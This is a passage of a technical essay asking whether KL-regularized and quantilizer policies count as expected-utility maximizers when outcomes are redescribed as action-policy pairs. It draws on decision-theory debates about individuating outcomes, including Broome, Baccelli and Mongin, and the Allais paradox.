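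If we have to pick one, we have more reason to think U2 expresses what the designer specified. Under any given policy, two actions differ in U2 by exactly the difference in their rewards, and U2 is the only utility with this property that averages to J. But this reason concerns the designer's intentions, and the agent's choices between policies give no support for picking U2.

### Impossible pairs and infinite penalties

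The last line of the table pairs b with a policy that never takes b, which cannot occur. U1 takes the logarithm of zero there, so the penalty is minus infinity and the utility is plus infinity. This doesn't change any policy's score, because the pair has probability zero under every policy. But the axioms cover all lotteries over pairs, including those that give this pair positive probability.

Continuity then fails. Drawing a from the base policy is worth 1, drawing b from it is worth 0, and the impossible pair is infinitely good. Continuity requires some mixture of the impossible pair and the pair worth 0 to be exactly as good as the pair worth 1. But any positive chance of the impossible pair makes the mixture infinitely good, and with no chance of it the mixture is worth 0. Independence also fails. The impossible pair is better than the pair worth 1, and independence requires it to stay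 better when each is mixed equally with the impossible pair, but both mixtures are infinitely good, so they tie.

There are two easy repairs. One can leave impossible pairs out of the outcome set, which loses nothing because no policy can produce them, or give them a finite value by convention, such as the policy's own score (0.307 in this case). Either repair restores the axioms for lotteries with finitely many prizes.

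U1 still has no upper bound, because it grows without limit as the probability of the drawn action approaches zero. A lottery over infinitely many possible pairs could therefore have an infinite expected U1, and continuity would fail again. U2 needs no repair. In Example A it stays between −0.693 and 1, and its value for the impossible pair is b's reward of 0 minus the full penalty.

If a policy can take an action the base policy never takes, U2 is minus infinity for everything that policy might do. Dropping impossible pairs doesn't remove this separate infinity, because these pairs can occur. To avoid it, one has to exclude such policies or choose a base policy that gives every action some probability.

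Even a finite penalty can disrupt training. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained simulated robots with base policies fitted to expert demonstrations. For each base policy, a neural network predicted the center and width of a bell curve over possible movements. The divergence between two such curves is always finite, but it grows without limit as the base policy's curve narrows. In states far from the demonstrations, the predicted width shrank towards zero. The penalty could then grow large enough to overflow the computer's arithmetic, and its gradients made learning slow and unstable.

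A minimum width would have kept the penalty finite, but Rudner and colleagues point out that it would still pull the robot towards bad guesses in unfamiliar states. They switched to a base policy whose uncertainty grows with distance from the demonstrations. The axioms hold equally well for all these finite penalties, so they can't be used to identify the one that is useless for training.

### The quantilizer

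Pairs also work for the quantilizer, as derived here. Let the utility of (x, pi) be r(x) if pi gives every action at most 1/q times its base probability, and r(x) − M otherwise, where M is a fixed positive penalty. The expected utility of a policy is then its expected reward, minus M if it exceeds this cap for any action.

In Example B, the quantilizer's fair coin scores 6. The best policy that breaks the cap always takes the action worth 10 and scores 10 − M. The quantilizer is therefore the best policy if M is above 4, and the two tie if M is exactly 4.

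Ranking every policy that breaks the cap below every policy that respects it requires a larger M. The worst policy within the cap splits its probability between the actions worth 0 and 1 and earns 0.5. To put "always 10" below that, M must be above 9.5. With M = 5, "always 10" would score 5 and beat the base policy's 3.25. We cannot tell which of these penalties the quantilizer has by watching it choose its favorite policy.

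With M = 12, the earlier failure of continuity disappears. "Always 10" now scores −2, so a lottery that runs the coin policy with probability 0.656 and "always 10" otherwise is worth as much as the base policy. Previously, mixing any amount of "always 10" into the coin policy produced a single policy that broke the cap. Now the lottery keeps the two policies separate, and only the pairs from "always 10" carry the penalty. The utility still jumps by 12 when a policy's probability for an action rises above the cap, but the continuity axiom allows this because it concerns only mixtures of lotteries.

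Another problem is that M has to grow with the rewards to describe the same quantilizer. Raising the 10 to 1,000 doesn't change the quantilizer's behavior, but its expected reward rises to 501. "Always 1,000" scores 1,000 − M, so M must now exceed 499, and an agent with the old penalty would abandon the cap.

### How machine-learning papers fold the penalty into the reward

Engineers often write the penalty into the reward for practical reasons, without any thought of the axioms. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Policy Gradient*, call this a "reward view" of the KL-regularized objective. In the notation used here, their reward is

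r(x) + beta ln pi0(x) − beta ln pi(x)

which is U1 with its logarithm split in two. Only the last term depends on pi, the very policy that the training is changing. As a function of the action alone, this reward shifts at every update. As a function of the pair, it never changes.

Wang and colleagues also interpret the base-policy term. Suppose the base policy was the best policy for some earlier, unknown reward plus an entropy bonus with the same weight beta. Then beta ln pi0(x) equals that earlier reward up to a constant, and J is, up to a constant, the sum of the old and new rewards plus an entropy bonus. On this reading, the penalty for leaving the base policy keeps the earlier reward in the objective.

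They acknowledge that real base policies may not meet these conditions, so they allow separate weights on the two logarithms. On all three simulated robots tested, separate weights gave a higher average total reward than the KL penalty. But results varied widely between runs, and on the hopping robot both methods ended with a lower reward than the policy they started from. The pair construction needs no change to allow separate weights, because the utility is still a function of the action and the policy.

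Although U1 depends on the policy, a training algorithm can treat it as a fixed reward for one small step, then recompute it. A small change in the policy changes both how often each action happens and what each action is worth, but the changes in worth average to zero under the policy. This is because a small change in ln pi(x), weighted by pi(x), equals the change in pi(x), and changes in probabilities sum to zero. Wang and colleagues derive this for whole trajectories, with some approximations in the discounting. For a single choice, it is exact.

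U2 has the same expectation as U1 but behaves differently. In Example A, the gap in U2 between a and b is 1 under every policy, so an algorithm that treated U2 as a fixed reward would push towards always taking a, and the penalty would have no effect. With U1, the gap is 1 at the fair coin, zero at 73.1 percent and −1.197 at 90 percent, so small steps lead to the optimum and stop there.

For this reason, the algorithms of Galashov et al. and Rudner et al., which include the full divergence in the return, also subtract it explicitly when they update the policy. The choice between U1 and U2 therefore makes no difference to the preferences represented, but it matters when implementing the algorithm.

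Some methods also change the base policy during training. Galashov and colleagues train it alongside the main policy, hiding some information from it so that it learns behavior that is useful across tasks. The same pair (x, pi) can then have different penalties at different times, so keeping a single utility function throughout training requires the outcome to be a triple that includes the current base policy.

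Korbak and colleagues object to calling this reward maximization. They grant that J is an expected reward under the right choice of reward, but call this "just a redescription" and say it gives no reason to choose that reward. They also note that the redescription fails for a related method of training language models, which measures divergence in the other direction and so averages over a target distribution instead of over the policy.

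Pairs can represent that method too. If we set the utility of every outcome to the score of the policy that produced it, as with k = 0 above, any finite score for policies becomes an expected utility. This answers the objection about coverage but strengthens the complaint about motivation, because the utility merely restates the score. U1 and U2 at least separate the reward for what happened from the penalty on the policy.

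### Indifference and random seeds

There are two other ways to make a randomizing policy optimal for some expected utility, and neither needs the policy in the outcome.

The simplest approach is to make the agent indifferent between the actions its policy might take. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that any policy is optimal under some reward function. The construction gives a reward of −1 to every action the policy never takes and the same higher reward to every action it might take. If the policy is deterministic, this makes it the only optimal one. In Example A, however, a and b become equally good, so the 73.1 percent policy is optimal along with every other. Indifference therefore permits the agent to randomize, but does not explain why it would reject getting a for certain or why it settles on 73.1 percent.

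An agent with utility U1 is also indifferent between its draws at the optimum, but only there. It strictly prefers the optimal policy to every other policy, because the values of the draws change with the policy.

The other approach is to put the source of randomness into the history. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah turns any policy into a maximizer by assigning a utility of 1 to the action the policy would take given the history so far, and 0 to any other action. This assumes that the history determines what the policy does. The research group AI Impacts restates the idea using the history of the entire world so far. A computer program that samples its actions usually gets its randomness from a number drawn beforehand, called a seed, and the history can include that seed.

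In Example A, let the seed s be drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and let the program take a when s is below 0.731 and b otherwise, so the seed determines its action. If a has utility 1 on seeds below 0.731 and b has utility 1 on the rest, the program scores 1, and any program that acts differently on a noticeable share of seeds scores less. Unlike indifference, this utility gives a strict preference for the program's own behavior.

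But the seed utility represents the wrong preference, because it ranks programs differently from J. A program that takes b when s is below 0.269 and a otherwise also takes a 73.1 percent of the time, so J gives it the top score. The seed utility gives it only 0.462, because it matches the original program only on the seeds between 0.269 and 0.731. That is lower than the 0.731 the seed utility gives a program that always takes a.

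Programs that use the seeds in the same order can also be ranked wrongly. Taking a on seeds below 0.95 scores 0.781 and taking it on seeds below 0.5 scores 0.769, but the second program, a fair coin, has the higher J (0.5 against 0.455).

We can show that no other utility over seeds and actions would do better. J depends only on how often a happens, so any two programs that take a on equally large sets of seeds must have the same expected utility. This requires the advantage of a over b to be the same for practically every seed. Expected utility is then linear in how often a happens, so some deterministic policy is always among the best.

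Writing down the seed utility also requires already knowing the figure of 73.1 percent, while U1 and U2 need only the reward, the base policy and the penalty weight. If the reward of b rises from 0 to 1, an agent maximizing U1 or U2 switches to choosing a and b with equal probability, but an agent with the seed utility still chooses a with probability 73.1 percent.

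## Do the axioms still rule anything out after the redescription?

Once the outcome includes the whole policy, the axioms rule out almost nothing about how an agent ranks policies. To prove this, let V be any function that gives each policy a real number, and let every pair be worth the number of the policy it contains:

U(x, pi) = V(pi)

The expected utility of running pi is the sum over x of pi(x) V(pi). The probabilities sum to one, so this equals V(pi), and expected utility ranks the policies as V does. All four axioms hold, as they do for the expectation of any real-valued function on outcomes. Setting V = J gives the regularized ranking, but the same proof works for any other real-valued V.

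The assignment can't be inconsistent because no two policies share an outcome. The outcomes of one policy can therefore have any value without changing another policy's value.

An agent might ignore reward and want its probability of taking action a to be as close as possible to 0.4. It ranks policies by V(pi) = −|pi(a) − 0.4|. In Example A, the policy that takes action a 40 percent of the time scores 0, the fair coin −0.1, the KL-regularized optimum −0.331, "always b" −0.4 and "always a" −0.6. Over plain actions, this agent violates betweenness in the same way as the regularized one, since it prefers a mixture to either action, but over pairs it is an expected-utility maximizer.

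### What the axioms still exclude

Expected utility ranks policies by assigning each one a number, so the ranking is complete and transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that numbers can represent any complete and transitive ranking of a finite set of options. But policies form a continuum, and numbers cannot represent every such ranking on a continuum.

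Some rankings of policies still can't be represented by numbers, including one a cautious designer might want. Suppose there are three actions, a, b and c, where a earns more than b and c is dangerous. The designer prefers whichever policy has the lower probability of c, however small the difference, and uses reward only to break ties. For each probability of c below 1, some policies rank higher than others because they divide the remaining probability between a and b differently. Numbers representing this ranking would therefore need a separate interval for each of these probabilities. Each interval would contain a fraction that is in none of the others, but there are uncountably many probabilities and only countably many fractions, so no such numbers exist.

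The axioms therefore still rule out giving safety absolute priority over reward in this way after the redescription. They allow any finite exchange rate between the two, however steep. They also allow the quantilizer's ranking, because it can be represented numerically as expected reward minus a large enough penalty M for breaking the cap.

### Why independence has nothing to act on

Independence links the preference between lotteries L and M to the preference between two mixtures, pL + (1 − p)N and pM + (1 − p)N. When p is below 1, both mixtures contain the outcomes of N. Two different policies never share an outcome, so at most one of the mixtures can be the lottery a policy produces. The axiom therefore holds vacuously for choices between policies and doesn't constrain how an agent ranks them.

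The theorem requires a set of lotteries closed under mixing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but the set of lotteries that policies produce is not closed. The missing lotteries are gambles between pairs, and the agent can't select any of them by choosing a policy.

A developer could still create some of these gambles by tossing a coin to decide which policy to install. Independence would constrain preferences over such gambles. An agent with V = J is indifferent between the fair-coin policy in Example A and a gamble that installs the optimal policy with probability 0.617 and "always a" otherwise. An agent with V = exp(J) ranks all policies in the same order, but is indifferent when that probability is 0.579. Preferences over installation gambles would therefore distinguish these two agents, but not U1 from U2, which have the same average under every policy.

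### Preferences between options that nobody could face

Distinguishing U1 from U2 would require preferences about options that no policy can offer, such as getting "a, from the optimal policy" for certain. The philosopher John Broome raised a general worry about such preferences. Leonard Savage's version of expected-utility theory, in which outcomes depend on uncertain states of the world, requires preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states. If one outcome is "I drink lemonade in hot weather", then some act must produce that outcome when the weather is cold. Describing outcomes more finely creates more of these nonsensical acts, and it is hard to see why a rational agent should have preferences about them.

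*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) reconstructs Broome's best-known case, which concerns transitivity. Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. These preferences form a cycle, but Maurice replies that staying home is cowardly when he could have gone mountaineering and respectable when he could have gone to Rome. If "home, having turned down Rome" and "home, having turned down mountaineering" are different outcomes, he can rank all four without a cycle, with the respectable stay at home first, then Rome, then mountaineering, then the cowardly stay at home.

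Transitivity now implies that Maurice prefers "home, having turned down Rome" to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because whenever mountaineering is on offer, staying home means turning it down. The axiom still constrains his preferences, but only between options he could never choose between. Preferences between options a person could actually choose between are called practical preferences. Broome concludes that rationality permits "any pattern of practical preferences whatsoever" unless it limits which outcomes may count as different.

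Redescribing outcomes as pairs of actions and policies is less extreme than the redescription in the Maurice example. Independence no longer rules anything out, but transitivity still forbids cyclic preferences among policies. Adding the menu of available policies to each outcome would remove that restriction too.

The philosopher James Dreier thinks the impossible comparisons can be useful as thought experiments. We can ask Maurice whether he prefers "home, having turned down Rome" to mountaineering. If he does, his redescription is sincere, and if he has never cared about such things, his cycle is a real inconsistency. Mamou replies that this test is neither necessary nor sufficient. Someone could have the same cycle because going to Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed home. Her reason is as good as Maurice's, but she needn't share his answer about mountaineering. Another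 person might have her motive and happen to give Maurice's answer, and would then pass the test for a reason unrelated to her cycle.

Dreier's test is even harder to apply to a regularized policy than to a person, who can at least be asked. A program that outputs action probabilities has no further behavior that would count as an answer, so we can only examine the designer's formula for J, which doesn't settle the question.

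### The charge of emptiness

Decision theorists voiced the broader objection decades ago, when people first used redescription to defend expected utility against counterexamples. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) collects three early statements of it. Howard Raiffa complained that with this flexibility, "no longer is zero the same as zero". Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson pointed out that one of Savage's postulates would become a tautology if theorists redefined the consequences after every apparent violation, so theorists have to accept some violations as real. Amos Tversky wrote that, without constraints on how to interpret consequences, the theory becomes "empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints".

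Tversky's two kinds of emptiness, descriptive and normative, matter to different people. An engineer may want to know whether a trained system maximizes expected utility, and with unrestricted pairs the answer is yes for every numerical ranking. That answer doesn't help a designer who wants to know whether a regularized objective is reasonable, because it is also yes for the agent aiming at 0.4.

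In *What are axiomatizations good for?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2019) define an axiomatization as a theorem that ties a decision rule to conditions on data one could presumably observe. By that definition, the pair construction axiomatizes very little. The observable data are choices between policies, and these only have to form an order that numbers can represent. Those are the conditions for a utility function over policies to exist, and they don't involve probability.

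One can also accept that the axioms rule nothing out after the redescription. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which expected-utility theory is a way of organizing an agent's beliefs and desires, not a test the agent could fail. On this view, writing J as an expected utility is a harmless change of notation, but it can't serve as a defense of J, because no agent could violate the axioms.

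### Three defects and a test

Baccelli and Mongin think the usual complaint, that redescription is too easy, misses what is wrong with particular redescriptions. Most philosophers have responded to that complaint with principles about when two outcomes may count as different. Baccelli and Mongin argue that a redescription can satisfy those principles and still have three defects.

One problem is that a redescription may save an axiom only by ensuring that its conditions are never met, which Baccelli and Mongin call logical triviality. Amartya Sen's example is a polite guest who takes the middle slice from three slices of cake but the small one when only the small and middle slices are on offer. This violates a basic consistency condition, that an option chosen from a larger menu should still be chosen from a smaller menu that contains it. If we redescribe each option to include the slices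 it leaves for others, neither menu contains the other, and the condition no longer applies. Baccelli and Mongin want the rescued axiom, combined with some of the agent's preferences, to imply the puzzling ones, so that the counterexample becomes a confirmation of the axiom.

A redescription is incomplete when a theorist doesn't apply it to every outcome it fits. Someone who adds regret to the one outcome that causes trouble should also add it to every other outcome in which the agent would feel regret.

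They consider theoretical insularity the most important defect. Redescriptions appeal to regret, disappointment or politeness without using the theories that decision theorists have already built for these things. As a remedy, they propose a test they call theoretical expansion, in which one develops the redescription using those theories and then checks whether it still both protects the axiom and yields the puzzling choices.

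### The Allais case

The Allais paradox illustrates the test. An agent chooses between P1 and Q1, and then between P2 and Q2. A ball drawn from an urn of 100 determines the prize, in millions of French francs.

| Lottery | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Q1 | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| P2 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Q2 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais recommended P1 over Q1 and Q2 over P2. No expected-utility maximizer can hold both strict preferences, because P1 beats Q1 exactly when 0.11 u(100) exceeds 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0), and P2 beats Q2 under the same condition. When the prizes are listed ball by ball, the two preferences violate Savage's sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence, which says that if two options give the same prize in some states, changing that common prize should not affect which option is better. Here the common prize on balls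 12 to 100 changes from 100 to 0.

In the standard redescription, a 0 on ball 11 comes with regret under Q1, because P1 would have paid 100 for certain, but not under Q2. Q1 and Q2 then differ on ball 11, so the sure-thing principle no longer applies. Baccelli and Mongin find all three defects here: the principle holds only vacuously, the redescription leaves out the regret on balls 1 to 10, where someone who chose P1 has passed up 500, and nobody has said how the agent weighs these regrets.

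The Allais paradox disappears when regret is modeled with the minimax-regret rule, which compares options ball by ball and picks the one whose largest regret is smallest. On balls 1 to 10, P1 and P2 each have a regret of u(500) − u(100), and on ball 11, Q1 and Q2 each have a regret of u(100) − u(0). Because these regrets are the same in both choices, an agent who picks P1 must also pick P2. The rule obeys the sure-thing principle, so it cannot produce Allais's choices of P1 and Q2.

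Disappointment is different because it depends on how a prize compares with the other prizes in the same lottery. Baccelli and Mongin follow a theory by the decision theorist David Bell and value a prize x at u(x) − d(E − x), where E is the lottery's expected prize and d is an increasing function of the shortfall. The expected prizes are 100 for P1, 139 for Q1, 11 for P2 and 50 for Q2.

They then apply a cautious rule that ranks lotteries by their worst value. They report that it picks P1 and Q2, but their own figures give P1 and P2. The worst value is u(0) − d(11) for P2 and u(0) − d(50) for Q2, and the larger shortfall makes Q2 worse. Averaging over the balls, however, produces Allais's choices for some choices of u and d. If u(x) is the square root of x, and d is a quarter of the square root of any shortfall (and zero otherwise), P1 scores 10 against 9.72 for Q1, and Q2 scores 0.65 against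 0.36 for P2.

So their conclusion survives the slip. Disappointment theory can reproduce the paradox, but only because changing the prize on balls 12 to 100 changes the expected prize, and with it the disappointment on the other balls. That is what the sure-thing principle forbids. Writing the disappointment into the outcomes makes the principle vacuous again. Neither theory gives both Allais's choices and a principle with any force. (Baccelli and Mongin judge redescription more favorably in the Ellsberg paradox, where it also revises the states of the world.)

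Like U2, Bell's formula takes the value of a prize and subtracts a penalty that depends on the whole lottery.

### Applying the tests to regularized policies

Incompleteness is not a problem for the pair construction, because U1 and U2 apply one formula to every pair that can occur. The Allais redescription, by contrast, adds regret to a single cell of a table.

J also does well on insularity. There is a formula for its best policy, a proof that this policy is unique, and an exact expression for how much J falls under any other policy. Beta specifies how the penalty trades off against reward.

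The redescription fails the test of logical triviality. Suppose we learn that an agent strictly prefers the fair coin to "always a", and "always a" to "always b". Independence over pairs implies nothing about how the agent ranks any other policy. The prediction that it will choose a 73.1 percent of the time comes entirely from J. This also brings back the dilemma from the Allais case, since independence over plain actions constrains the agent's preferences but forbids the preference for randomizing, while independence over pairs allows that preference but doesn't constrain how the agent ranks policies.

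In an earlier article on the same theme, *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (2020), Mongin and Baccelli question whether a feeling such as disappointment belongs in the outcome. They think it more natural to leave outcomes alone and let the feeling affect how the agent evaluates them, as theories outside expected utility do. J over plain actions already has this form. On their view, then, a regularized agent is best described as evaluating ordinary outcomes by a rule other than expected utility.

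Another of their arguments applies less well to U1. Q1 amounts to an 11 percent chance of a second lottery, which pays 500 with probability 10/11 and 0 otherwise, and an 89 percent chance of 100. Q2 is the same, except that 0 replaces the 100. Once the second lottery begins, a 0 should disappoint the agent equally in both cases, because 500 is the only prize it has just missed. Yet the redescription attaches the bad feeling to only one of them. The log-ratio penalty in U1 avoids this problem. When a policy draws its action in two stages, the log-ratios of the stages add up to the log-ratio of the whole draw, and the second stage's log-ratio doesn't depend on what the first stage might have produced instead.

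A defender could also argue that the construction sensibly limits independence to gambles decided by an outside coin. Gilboa and colleagues discuss how readers react to limited axioms. Independence restricted to lotteries whose prizes are prime numbers of dollars looks absurd, although it is logically weaker than the full axiom. Independence restricted to lotteries without very small probabilities seems reasonable, because experiments show that people handle small probabilities badly. The limit to outside coins is closer to the second case, since J averages linearly over chance in the environment. But the defender still needs a reason, independent of the redescription, to treat an agent's own randomizing differently.

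### How much the outcome records

The triviality proof relies on each outcome recording the entire policy. If outcomes record less, different policies can share outcomes, and the axioms start to constrain the ranking again.

Suppose the outcome records only the action taken and the probability that the policy gave it. The value of a policy is then

V(pi) = sum over x of pi(x) u(x, pi(x))

Each term depends only on one action's probability, so V must be a sum of functions, one for each action, and each function must be zero when its action has probability zero. J has this form, and it comes from the utility U1, which depends on the policy only through pi(x).

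With two actions, this restriction has no effect, because the probability of a determines the probability of b. For any V, we can let b's term be pi(b) times the value of "always b" and let a's term make up the difference. With three actions, it does have an effect. Consider these six policies, written as the probabilities of a, b and c:

| Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|
| 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
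| 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 | 1/3, 1/6, 1/2 |
| 1/2, 1/6, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 |

In both groups, each action has each of the three probabilities exactly once, so the values in the two groups must add up to the same total. An agent that prefers every policy in group 1 to every policy in group 2 therefore violates the axioms, and we could discover this by offering it choices between policies.

This smaller outcome also reduces the freedom in the utility function. With three or more actions, U1 is the only continuous utility of this kind that averages to J for every policy. If there were two such utilities, their difference at each action, multiplied by that action's probability, would have to sum to zero for every policy. This forces each product to be proportional to its action's probability, with the same constant for all actions, and the constant must then be zero. U2 is ruled out because it depends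 on the whole divergence, which can't be calculated from the probability of one action when there are three or more.

The axioms still allow a lot of odd behavior. For example, the agent that wants its probability of a to be near 0.4 still counts as an expected-utility maximizer. Write p for pi(a), the probability of taking a. We can give a a utility of 1 if p is at most 0.4 and (0.8 − p)/p if p is higher, and give every other action a utility of 0. The expected utility is then 0.4 − |p − 0.4|, which gives the same ranking as before.

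Economists tend to distrust objectives built from separate functions of each probability. Gilboa and colleagues describe a result by Peter Fishburn about rules that multiply the value of each prize by a function f of its probability and add up the products. Unless f is linear, which gives expected utility, such a rule violates stochastic dominance, meaning that moving probability from a worse prize to a better one can lower a lottery's ranking. J has a slightly different form, because its entropy term doesn't multiply the reward, but it also violates stochastic dominance. In Example A, moving from the optimum to "always a" lowers J, even though it only shifts probability from a reward of 0 to a reward of 1.

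Alternatively, the outcome could record the action and a single number, the policy's divergence D from the base policy. Then

V(pi) = sum over x of pi(x) u(x, D)

The same utilities apply to all policies with the same divergence, so V must be linear in the probabilities across those policies. An agent choosing between them behaves like an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. J meets this linearity condition, with U2 as the utility.

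With two actions, the restriction again rules nothing out. At most two policies have any given divergence, one on each side of the base policy, and we can always choose u(a, D) and u(b, D) to match both of their values. With three actions, the restriction can matter. If the base policy is uniform, all six policies in the table have a divergence of 0.087 nats. Two of them give a probability 1/3. Averaged over those two policies, every action has probability 1/3, and the same is true of the average over the other four. By linearity, both sets have the same average value, so those two policies cannot both have a higher value than each of the other four. The agent aiming to take a with probability 0.4 would need them to, since 1/3 is closer to 0.4 than 1/2 or 1/6 is. The axioms therefore rule that agent out if outcomes record only the action and the divergence.

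| Recorded besides the action | Form that V must take | Utility that gives J | Agent aiming at 0.4, with three actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole policy | Any real-valued function | U1, U2 and many others | Allowed |
| Probability of the action taken | Sum of separate functions | U1 | Allowed |
| Divergence from a uniform base policy | Linear among equally divergent policies | U2 | Ruled out |
| Nothing | Linear everywhere | None | Ruled out |

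An expected-utility representation of J that uses only the divergence doesn't fit many other agents, which partly answers the charge that the redescription is empty. But the axioms don't specify how much an outcome description should record, so anyone who finds a violation can always add more detail to remove it.

### A prediction that could fail

The sharpest tests come from J itself. Fix the KL penalty, the base policy and beta, and divide the formula for the optimal probability of a by the formula for b. The constant Z cancels:

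pi*(a) / pi*(b) = [ pi0(a) / pi0(b) ] exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / beta )

Adding or removing other options changes the probabilities of a and b but not their ratio, as long as the base policy's odds between a and b stay the same. This property is called Luce's condition, after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce.

In Example A, the odds of a against b are 2.718 to 1. If we add a third action with reward 1 and the base policy gives each action probability 1/3, the probability of a falls from 0.731 to 0.422 and that of b from 0.269 to 0.155, but the odds are still 2.718 to 1. The formula also predicts that, with beta = 1, raising the reward of a by 1 multiplies its odds against every other action by 2.718.

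The proviso about the base policy matters because, if the new action is just a rewording of a, the base policy may divide a's original probability between the two versions, giving each 1/4 and leaving b with 1/2. The odds of the original a against b then halve, while the two versions together still have probability 0.731. The formula gives this result, but applying it requires knowing the base policy. If the base policy is free to vary, a single observed policy tests nothing, because every policy that gives all actions positive probability is optimal for some base policy. In Example A, choosing a with probability 0.4 is optimal if the base policy chooses it with probability 0.197.

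With the base policy fixed, Luce's condition distinguishes between agents that all satisfy the axioms over pairs. The quantilizer in Example B takes the actions worth 2 and 10 equally often. Add a fifth action worth 20 and make the base policy uniform over all five, keeping q = 1/2. The quantilizer now takes the actions worth 20 and 10 with probability 0.4 each, and the action worth 2 with probability 0.2. The odds of 10 against 2 have gone from 1 to 2, although neither reward changed and the base policy still gives the two actions equal probability. The odds would have stayed the same for a KL-regularized optimum. A trained model that violated Luce's condition might be following a different objective, or its training might have stopped before reaching the optimum.

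## When is the probability of an action a legitimate part of its outcome?

Under the utility U2 in Example A, action a is worth 0.889 when the optimal policy produces it and 0.307 when a policy that always takes a produces it. The action and its reward are the same in both cases. Anyone who offers U2 as a justification for regularizing, and not only as a change of notation, has to explain why a is worth 0.582 less in the second case. The axioms can't settle this, because they place no limit on how outcomes are divided. Philosophers have therefore proposed rules, called principles of individuation, for when two outcomes count as different.

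### Three principles

Baccelli and Mongin review three such principles, following a classification by the philosopher Lara Buchak.

- John Broome: two outcomes count as different exactly when some difference between them makes a preference for one of them rational.
- James Dreier: two outcomes are different if and only if the agent actually prefers one to the other.
- Philip Pettit: two outcomes are different if and only if they differ in properties that the agent desires or wants to avoid.

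Suppose someone receives a ten-dollar bill. Under Broome's principle, its serial number makes no difference to the outcome, because nothing about the number makes it rational to prefer one bill to another. Under the other two principles, the number matters if the person likes even numbers.

Broome's principle depends on what "rational" means. In a thin sense, a preference is rational if it fits the agent's other preferences, whatever they are. In a thick sense, the desires behind it must also be justified. Sen's polite guest, who avoids the largest slice of cake, passes the thin test once we assume he wants to be polite. For the thick test, we must also ask whether politeness was appropriate at that table.

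Dreier's objection is more serious. A theorist can often rationalize a set of preferences by crediting the agent with some unusual extra preference, but if the agent doesn't have it, the apparent violation of the axioms is real. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, argues that Broome's principle is too strict. Suppose rationality requires indifference between x and y, but someone prefers x and pays to get it. The principle forces us to give x and y the same utility, so her choice counts as a failure to maximize expected utility. Schwarz thinks she chose correctly, given what she wanted, and that only her desire was irrational.

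Dreier's own principle avoids both objections but is hard to apply, because a theorist must find out whether the agent distinguishes the outcomes as the theorist does, and then whether the agent cares about the distinction. A guest, for example, may know what politeness requires and ignore it. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that Pettit's principle is independent of Dreier's, since the properties an agent desires are her reasons for her preferences. They favor Dreier's principle, with Broome's as a fallback when nobody can gather the evidence and the agent's reason is obvious.

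With a regularized policy, we also have to decide whose preferences count. These tests suit the designer better than the program, because the designer has reasons for the ranking J and can state them.

### Four readings of the penalty

The verdict depends on what the penalty stands for. The table lists four possibilities.

| What the penalty stands for | Broome's principle | Dreier's and Pettit's principles | What the outcome should record |
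|---|---|---|---|
| A cost of deliberation or control | Passes | Pass if the agent bears the cost | The cost |
| The effect of others predicting the policy | Passes | Pass if the agent minds the effect | The others' response |
| Harm that the reward leaves out | Fails | Fail | The harm |
| A value placed on chances | Disputed | Pass if the agent has this desire | The probabilities |

### A cost of deliberation or control

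Acting reliably can take effort. An archer who wants to hit the target every time has to concentrate harder than one who accepts some misses. The economists Lars-Göran Mattsson and Jörgen Weibull modeled choice this way, with a penalty for the effort of moving away from a default distribution of actions. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun treat the divergence from the default as a penalty for processing information.

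If each nat takes one unit of effort in Example A, always taking a requires 0.693 units and taking it 73.1 percent of the time requires 0.111. It is rational to prefer "a, after little effort" to "a, after much effort", and anyone who dislikes effort does. All three principles therefore allow these to count as different outcomes. The outcome only needs to record the effort. The matching utility is U2, because the agent has made the same effort whichever action comes up.

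We can test this reading by removing the effort. If a machine could hit the target for the archer, he would use it every time. Likewise, an agent that randomized only to save effort would choose a with certainty if doing so took no extra effort. A language model is already in this position, because sampling a response of a given length takes the same computation however far the model's probabilities are from the base policy's. The penalty is part of the training objective and adds no computation when the model runs.

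Models of rational inattention include a related penalty for learning which situation the agent is in. The usual measure is the average KL divergence between the agent's policy in each situation and its average policy across situations. Example A has only one situation, so the policy and its average are the same, and the penalty is zero even for "always a".

Suppose instead that there are two equally likely situations, one where action a earns 1 and action b earns 0, and one where the rewards are reversed. Choosing the better action 73.1 percent of the time in each now requires 0.111 nats of information, as in Example A. Always taking action a still requires none, but its KL penalty from a uniform base policy is 0.693 nats. Rational inattention therefore supports the KL penalty only if the base policy matches the agent's average behavior.

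### Being predicted

A tennis player who always serves to the same side makes the serve easier to return. In psychological game theory, a player's payoff can also depend directly on what others believe, as when someone enjoys surprising a friend. In both cases, it is rational to care how predictable an action was, so the distinction again satisfies all three principles.

In one case, the damage from being predicted exactly equals the KL penalty. Suppose a gambler knows the policy, and a bookmaker offers odds that would be fair under the base policy. The gambler divides all her money between the actions in proportion to the policy's probabilities (Kelly betting). When action x comes up, her wealth is multiplied by pi(x)/pi0(x). Under the optimal policy in Example A, her wealth is multiplied by 1.46 if a comes up and by 0.54 if b does, and her log-wealth grows by 0.111 on average. If the policy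 always takes a, she doubles her money every time. An agent that loses beta for each unit of growth in the gambler's log-wealth has the utility U1.

But this disadvantage disappears when nobody can observe or infer the policy, and J still includes the penalty. When others do respond to the policy, the outcome should record their response, as in "serve to the left, receiver waiting on the left". Many different policies can produce that outcome, so the independence axiom still constrains preferences to some extent, which it no longer does when each outcome contains the whole policy.

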